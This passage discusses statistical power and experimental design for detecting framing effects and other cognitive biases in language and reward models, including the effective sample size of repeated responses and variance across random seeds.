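The formula is only approximate for small numbers, but a few dozen problems would be enough to detect a framing effect as large as the one in 1981. Detecting a typical modern effect takes more problems, and distinguishing two sources of an effect takes more still. To detect a 10-point difference between the framing effects of two reward models, such as those trained on real and shuffled labels, the researchers would need about 785 problems per wording for each model if each model's choices were close to evenly divided.

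Testing every problem in both wordings can reduce these numbers. A model can answer each wording in a separate conversation with no memory of the other, which is hard to arrange with people. If 15% of problems change from the gamble to the sure option under the gain wording and 5% change the other way, the net effect is 10 points, and about 155 problems are enough. Reward models also give scores, so researchers can compare the sure option's lead in score instead of recording only which option wins.

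Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not replace writing more problems. If m responses to each of k problems have a correlation of ρ within problems, they carry about as much information as

k · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent responses. Jev's 15,000 responses came from 30 conjunction scenarios, with 500 responses to each. Since it was always wrong on nine and always right on eleven, ρ must have been at least about 0.73. The 15,000 responses were therefore worth at most about 41 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would give a margin of error of less than 1 percentage point around the 54% error rate, but the margin for new scenarios of the same kind is at least 15 points.

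Kraishan avoided this mistake by treating each problem, not each response, as one observation. With only five problems per bias, even large average shifts could be inconclusive. Loss aversion had an average score of −0.586, the largest in the experiment, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.914 to 0.031, which includes zero.

The researchers would also need to train several reward models on each version of the labels, using different random seeds, and compare the differences between versions with the differences between seeds. In the cross-tuning experiment, framing scores differed by up to 0.35 between models that had the same base and instruction data but different seeds. With only one reward model per version, a difference of that size between versions could be due to the seeds, however many problems the researchers used to measure it.
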